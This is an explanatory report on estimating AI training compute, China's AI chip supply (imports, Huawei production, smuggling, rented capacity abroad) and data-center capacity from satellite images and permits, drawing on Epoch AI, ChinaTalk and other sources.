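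One public estimate shows how large the error could be. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted that the figure Anthropic disclosed includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes similar estimates on LessWrong, replied by revising his own figures for Claude Opus 4.x, which he had derived from prices and profit margins. The table gives his old and new assumptions and the numbers of tokens and operations they imply.

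| | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The estimate fell by a factor of four, though no single assumption was wildly wrong. The run still lasts just under three months at 40% utilization, because a quarter of the operations takes about the same time on half as many chips, each running at half the speed. Nesov's new figures are still guesses, and he chose them to fit the disclosure, so the fit doesn't confirm them. He also suspects that Anthropic keeps training old models on more data, in which case the assumption about the best number of tokens per parameter would fail.

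Anthropic's statement is also vague, since it gives no figure for any particular model and "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic also benefits from reporting low compute, which makes its researchers look efficient and supports its policy proposals. However, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports McCandlish's view that the disclosure hurts the company competitively. Since June, Anthropic has also asked regulators to lower their threshold for large developers to 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The statement is probably true, but outsiders can't use it to correct a specific entry in a database.

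If public estimates tend to be too high, averaging several of them won't help, because estimators make the same mistakes when they share assumptions, such as typical utilization or the idea that a leading model must have used a leading amount of compute. Forecasts built on the estimates may also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Model counts* lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model with an estimated training compute above 10^26, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 based on the trend. If the estimates for many closed models are too high, the true number could be considerably lower.

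### The same ability from fewer operations

Kaplan explains the low figures by saying that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Analysts usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three figures. Epoch AI found that the requirement halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed a factor of about 4. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the rate higher, at about 6.

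For a regulator, there is a large difference between the compute needed for a given ability falling threefold a year and falling sixfold. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today, a developer could reach it with 10^25 in a little over two years at the lower rate, and in about 15 months at the higher one. California and New York both use 10^26 operations to define the models their AI laws cover, according to 机器之心. Kaplan expects that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run.

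Such rates don't apply equally to every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations, but by 4 in a run of 10^25. Measured progress therefore depends on the size of the runs compared. A developer with few chips may benefit less from a published method than the company that invented it, so an analyst who applies the frontier's rate of progress to a small Chinese developer could overestimate that developer's capabilities.

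### Compute that the estimates miss

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*. For example, it took 96% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours. Counting only the pretraining tokens therefore missed little of the total. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and on training data that other models generate, and current rules often don't count the compute used for either.

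Reinforcement learning is hard to include in an estimate because developers seldom publish how much text their models generated during it. Generating a token takes 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 generated 5 trillion tokens and was trained on all of them once, this would add 8 × (37 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 45% of the pretraining compute. An estimate based on chip-hours would include this stage if the developer's figure covers it.

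Figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's article show how much the later stages can contribute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
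| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, so pretraining can't explain much of the 22-point gap in their scores. OpenAI improved o1 and o3 mainly through large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored lower than o1 and o3. Kaplan selected these examples to argue against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies should limit their models by pretraining loss. But Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

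The timing of wider progress is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, but that alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

Kaplan considers pretraining loss a much better indicator of capability than total compute, though he objects to using it as a limit. Outsiders who have a model's weights can measure its loss on any text. For closed models, they depend on the developer's figures, which they can't compare across developers who use different texts. OpenAI's recent figures, measured on its own code, are between 0.7 and 0.8, and Anthropic's are below 0.25, but this difference doesn't show whose models are better.

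Distillation causes a different error, because the compute that trained the teacher model doesn't appear in the student's total. DeepSeek-V3 learned reasoning from an R1 model in a post-training stage that took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of its total training compute. A developer that distills a competitor's model saves still more, because the competitor paid to train the teacher.

BackslashN saw Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, a government could train one secretly on fewer chips. Nesov was less pessimistic. He reasoned that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a copycat would still need 10^26 operations, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. At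 40% utilization, 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 2,900, which are much easier to hide.

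## Counting AI chips from sales, customs and production records

How many large training runs a country can carry out depends on how many chips it has. No public register lists them, so analysts piece together an inventory from company accounts, customs statistics, court cases and estimates of factory output. Because a new chip can be many times faster than an old one, they first convert the chip counts to a common unit.

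### The H100-equivalent

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is computing capacity equal to the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs 10^15 such operations per second, so it counts as about 0.5 H100e. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to stay within US export limits, counts as 0.15. Huawei's older 910C doesn't support this 8-bit format, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed and gets about 0.76.

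The H100e unit leaves out memory, networking and software. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions that have the same processor and therefore the same H100e rating. One version reads 1.6 terabytes per second from its memory and the other reads 4, which makes the second much better at generating long answers. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the H20 has a low rating, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at serving users. The H800 counts as a full H100e even though its connections to other chips are slower than the H100's.

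Poor software can keep a chip far below its rated speed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI therefore thinks counting Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents probably overstates their usable computing power.

### Adding up China's capacity

The capacity available to Chinese companies is

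legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − losses + capacity rented abroad.

ChinaTalk estimated most of these terms in April 2026:

| Term | Main records | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | accounts of Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | Chinese companies' reports, estimates of Huawei's output | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | court cases, press investigations | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
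| Rented abroad | tenders, reports on data center projects | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Losses | none | not subtracted | |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk considers rented capacity the most uncertain term in the estimate. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The estimate also includes a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which is a guess. But the smuggling term has the widest range relative to its size, with an upper end seven times the lower one.

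The range for the total is probably too wide, because its ends are the sums of the lower and upper ends of the four ranges. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were far too high or far too low at once. If the errors are independent, a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million would be enough. The count also ignores chips that have burned out. If a tenth of the 1.8 million H100e inside China no longer worked, the total would fall by 180,000.

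A second ChinaTalk article started from how much computing Chinese companies need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, but the close agreement is partly luck, since each considered his own figure rough. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. This is a weak check on ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia and Huawei from Epoch AI.

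China's share of the world's capacity depends on whether analysts count by location or by user. Epoch AI's database of chip imports, updated on November 12, 2026, combines customs records with domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million was 14% of a world total of 20 million, or 9% without the rented chips, which are outside China.

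The April total is now out of date. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put rented capacity at about a fifth of China's supply. It estimated that the rented chips suitable for frontier training alone were equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. These figures imply a total of around 6 million, about twice the April estimate. China probably didn't gain enough chips in seven months to explain the whole increase, so part of it must come from the change of model.

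A stricter approach is to count only computing systems whose existence someone has verified. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such data from Epoch AI to compare countries. Its staff treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they lacked information.

Chinese officials publish totals in petaflops or exaflops, which are speeds of 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second. A reader's comment below ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, at the end of 2025. The comment quotes the figure without its numerical precision. The figure equals 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit. It is also unclear which facilities officials count and whether they include smuggled chips. The 16-bit reading is close to ChinaTalk's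 estimate for chips inside China, but the match would not help verify that estimate if the reading were chosen because it fits.

### Legal sales

Legal imports are the best documented part of the count because the sellers are publicly traded companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, and analyst and media coverage. When a company reports only revenue, an analyst divides it by an assumed price to estimate how many chips it sold.

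Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the company had since stopped these shipments. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion corresponds to 80,000 chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this adds about 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

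Counting export licenses would produce a very different estimate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200 and AMD MI325X chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. In July, a Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Counting approved chips as delivered would therefore have overstated legal imports many times over.

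Chips that have left the factory may not be in use. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the count is wrong. The same article reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, which fits the revenue much better.

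Sources differ on whether chips in Hong Kong count as having reached China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), but United Nations trade statistics treat it as a separate customs territory and so count a chip sent from Hong Kong to Shenzhen as an export.

### What customs records can show

Customs officers record goods by broad category and value. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses a category for processors and controllers, which accounted for $304 billion of world imports in 2023. This category also includes processors for phones, cars and household appliances. Many AI chips cross borders already installed in servers, which customs officers record as computers.

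Chip import figures can greatly understate how many chips a country uses. The United States has about a quarter of the world's economic output and probably uses a similar share of its chips, but it recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, 3% of the world total, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*. Much of the difference is probably chips that arrived inside finished products. Analysts of AI chips therefore have to look at server imports too, and estimate how much of their value comes from AI chips.

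### Inferring Huawei's output from its memory supply

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic capacity in ChinaTalk's count. It is privately owned, and analysts infer its output largely from its supplies of parts. An AI chip needs one or more processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), memory to feed them data, and packaging to join the two. The scarcest part limits how many chips a manufacturer can finish, which is why Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks all three.

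For Huawei, the scarcest part in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US restrictions took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips the remaining stock can supply involves four steps:

1. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes. If Huawei received 80% of them, it had about 166 million gigabytes.
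2. Huawei then made about 300,000 Ascend 910B chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910C chips with 128 gigabytes each. Those chips contain 97 million gigabytes.
3. About a fifth of chips fail in packaging, so Huawei used up nearly 122 million gigabytes to make them.
4. The remaining 45 million gigabytes, with the same failure rate, are enough for 280,000 more 910C chips.

The result depends heavily on the share of the stacks that Huawei is assumed to have received. The remainder would supply 150,000 chips if that share was 70%, and 410,000 if it was 90%. Epoch AI also assumes that smuggled HBM met part of Huawei's needs in 2025, which would have left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

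Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 combines four supplies of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

If each Ascend 950 counts as 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.76, these chips total about 870,000 H100e. Epoch AI reports 880,000, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e it expects from Nvidia. Nvidia makes only about four times as many chips, but its average chip is more than six times as fast.

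The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but this is limited support for the estimate. The HBM calculation covers only half of the chips, and Epoch AI took the figure for the other half, 750,000 950PRs, from a Tom's Hardware report about Huawei's plans. If both news reports relied on the same company forecast, both figures could be too high.

Estimates of Huawei's output have risen a great deal. In July 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910 chips for that year. Epoch AI now believes Huawei made 800,000.

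Chips counted as Chinese domestic production can contain foreign parts. A teardown of a Huawei 910C found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. IFP's *The H20 Problem* estimates that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make by themselves. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that with Chinese HBM alone Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

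The unit of measurement matters here too. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in H100e but 1.4% in total memory speed. The second comparison may be more relevant for a company that mainly wants to serve users.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling have large errors because they have to include undiscovered cases. The figures below all come from a comparison in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and are in H100e, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

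| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates aren't independent, since both later ones build on the work of CNAS. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e. Epoch AI converted the same estimate to about 103,000 H100e, since roughly a third of those chips were older and slower A100s.

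Epoch AI uses two kinds of evidence. The first is a list of court cases and press reports about chips that went missing outside China or were allegedly diverted there. These chips add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia located about 86,000. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

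Epoch AI has to assume a detection rate to estimate total smuggling from known cases. Suppose that 150,000 H100e in the known cases arrived. The true total would be 600,000 if investigators and journalists detect 25% of smuggling, 1.5 million if they detect 10%, and less than 190,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's central assumption of 25% is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

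The second kind of evidence comes from sellers inside China, where the trade is legal and reporters can talk to them. Multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales per seller gives a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diversion. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

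Trade statistics are another source. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price per unit of capacity in the Supermicro case, that would be about 180,000 H100e. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other recording where they were going next.

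A single case can change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. Future indictments could raise it again even if smuggling had stopped.

### Chips in Malaysia, users in China

As the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Customs records list a chip rented out in Malaysia under that country, and ownership databases list it under the cloud company, but its user may be a Chinese AI developer.

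Identifying who uses the chips often takes several documents. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100e of capacity added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that likely have Chinese tenants. DayOne operates the two largest sites in Johor and gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk infers that this is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show what ByteDance uses the chips for.

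In April, ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader correctly objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training. The heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the data center. By November, ChinaTalk counted rented chips as a third of the capacity China could use to train frontier models. It also cited Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled such chips.

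New US rules on chip rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. With these rules, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of capacity. Data centers that already provide such access have 90 days to get a license.

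National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 it is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run.

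How much rented capacity China will lose is uncertain. The rules exempt capacity that companies use exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that picks the next video a user sees, and ByteDance could try to claim this exemption for some of its chips. ChinaTalk also thinks the rules don't yet cover data centers inside the United States. In its model, blocking another tenth of China's rented capacity delays the growth of China's frontier computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

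The rules will also create better records. Suppliers generally need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the product, quantity, processing performance, destination and end users. Officials could use these reports to total the shipments in H100-equivalents, without guessing prices or chip types from customs data. Outside analysts will benefit only if the government publishes the totals.

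## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Sales and customs records give a rough count of a country's chips, but they rarely show where the chips are or whether they are switched on. Satellite images can show large data centers and much of the equipment that cools and powers them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a public directory that covered 86 sites in September 2026. For each site, Epoch AI estimates the IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. It then converts that power into H100-equivalents (H100e).

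### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most leads on data centers come from company announcements, news articles, social media posts and other people's databases. For example, Epoch's researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

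From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation close to the same building. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, standing on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, most of them diesel, form a row along the side of the building. An American substation looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it, whereas Chinese substations are often indoors, with only the cables showing. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's directory wrote that study.

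### From cooling fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the owner expects them to draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that the team often has little other information about power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

The researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From these they worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI then applies two formulas:

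IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Peak PUE compares maximum capacities, not average consumption. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information. A site with 100 MW of IT power would therefore need 120 or 140 MW in total.

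Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a test of the cooling model. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document puts their nominal capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure converts to

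144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

The two results differ by less than 1%, which is good evidence that the model sizes cooling towers correctly. But neither result is a measurement of heat. The convention assumes that the towers cool the water by 10 °F (5.6 °C). If they cooled it by half as much, the same flow would carry away half as much heat.

The match doesn't confirm the IT power either. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power per building, but 210.5 MW of cooling could support at least 175 MW if the cooling overhead is no larger than the peak PUE of 1.2 implies. Some of the seven towers may be spares, or the towers may serve more than one building.

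### From megawatts to chips

When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can calculate the IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI uses an IT overhead of 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Its *Colossus 1*, on the data center xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, lists 139 MW for 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. If those were all H100s, each accounted for about 1.22 kW of server power (139 MW ÷ 1.14 ÷ 100,000).

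Most companies don't disclose their chips, so Epoch AI has to run the calculation the other way:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead is the ratio of a whole server's power to the power of its AI chips. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for the two overheads. A chip rated at 1 kW then needs 1.74 kW, so 100 MW can run about 57,000 such chips. The equivalent number of H100s depends on the type of chip.

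The chip type is usually an educated guess. Epoch AI estimates which chips the owner was buying and assumes that they went into service three months after the sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, TPU v6e and v7. This guess depends on the sales estimates from the previous section, so the resulting estimate of a site's computing capacity can't serve as an independent check on them.

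A published chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack containing 72 B200 chips, but people in the industry often use the name for a single chip. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* estimated that 200 MW of cooling was enough for roughly "110k GB200 NVL72". If that meant racks, the cooling would be spread over 7.9 million chips at 25 watts each, which is impossibly low. Reading the figure as a count of chips gives a reasonable 1.8 kW each.

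### Huawei's Horinger site

For example, analysts have tracked Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, over time with few official figures. The table shows estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, with running totals for the site. The last two rows are forecasts.

| Date | Building that starts operating | Total IT power | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
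| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Building 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Building 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Crews began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. The West and South zones later got the dense cooling that AI chips need. Epoch AI leaves the North zone out of the count because it didn't get this cooling.

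The researchers considered Building 1 operational in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and some of its cooling fans were turning. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves colored smears in the image. In March 2026 the researchers saw what looked like condensed water vapor above Building 1's towers. They saw none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it, and concluded that the building wasn't running at full capacity. By May its fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside. Spinning fans are good evidence that a building is in use, but they don't show how many of its racks contain chips.

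A local government announcement reported that a "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 had gone through around September 23, and Epoch AI added three months for installing the servers. The date for Building 6 is the average of two forecasts, one based on the roughly two years that earlier buildings took and the other on the estimated 550 days that a similar Huawei building in the city of Wuhu took.

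The forecast for Building 6 also depends heavily on an assumed occupancy rate. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI assumes that these will be Ascend 950DT chips, each worth about half an H100. It then multiplies by 76%, the reported occupancy rate of server racks in the wider Horinger district, to get about 38,000 H100e. If every rack were full, the building would add 50,000. Huawei has reason to fill its own halls if it has the chips, so the district average may be too low for this building.

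Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article on Epoch AI's study of the site, reports that the three operating buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It also lists power capacities of 286 MW for the four buildings with dense cooling, 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators.

The 286 MW figure is consistent with the directory's forecast of 216 MW for the same four buildings if 286 MW is the total facility power and 216 MW is for the computers alone, which would imply a peak PUE of about 1.3. In that case, the substation is just large enough for the whole site, and the generators could run the computers but not all the cooling. The substation and generator capacities are useful checks on the power estimate, but neither depends on the type of chips inside.

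### The same power, different computing capacity

Horinger has 72% of Omaha's power capacity (170 MW compared with 237 MW) but only 41% of its computing capacity (81,000 H100e compared with 199,000). The difference comes almost entirely from Omaha's third building. Google's first two buildings there total 158 MW and 88,000 H100e, which is close to Horinger. The third adds 79 MW but 111,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that it contains newer chips. Epoch AI also assumes that the third building was running by the end of June 2026, because images from mid-May showed little construction work left.

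Epoch AI forecasts an even larger effect in Omaha. It expects a fifth building to add about 400,000 H100e on 79 MW in 2028, ten times the capacity of the first building, which uses the same power and could look identical from above.

Chinese sites vary as well. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a data center in Hebei province that has almost the same IT power as Horinger but well under half its computing capacity, because it uses Nvidia's H20 chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's 910C chips. The table compares these three sites with Omaha and the two Memphis data centers. The largest of the six is the Memphis site described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

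| Site | Likely chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1 | mostly Nvidia H100 and H200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 810 |
| Google Omaha | four types of Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
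| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

An analyst who used the Ulanqab ratio and wrongly assumed that Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with Huawei's 910C chips would estimate about 94,000 H100 equivalents, three times the correct number.

Power becomes a less reliable guide to a site's computing capacity as chips improve. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At these rates, computing capacity per megawatt at the leading sites doubles about every 23 months. An analyst who applied a two-year-old ratio of computing capacity to power to a new American site would underestimate its capacity by about half.

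### How large the errors are

A cooling unit's capacity depends on how its owner operates it. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. In practice, the model's estimates have been more accurate than that. They were very close in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

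These results make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference data. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that gives an 80% range of 121 to 238 MW. Omaha's 237 MW is just inside that range. The factor doesn't include the error from guessing the wrong chips, so estimates of computing capacity are less certain.

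Using several sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of total power per building, some from reported figures and some from their cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Someone who had found only the highest figure would have overestimated the power by 29%.

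The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat with the same number of fans. They caught the mistake because the resulting estimate, 1.5 GW, was far too high for a building of that size. They might have missed it if it had inflated the estimate by only 50%.

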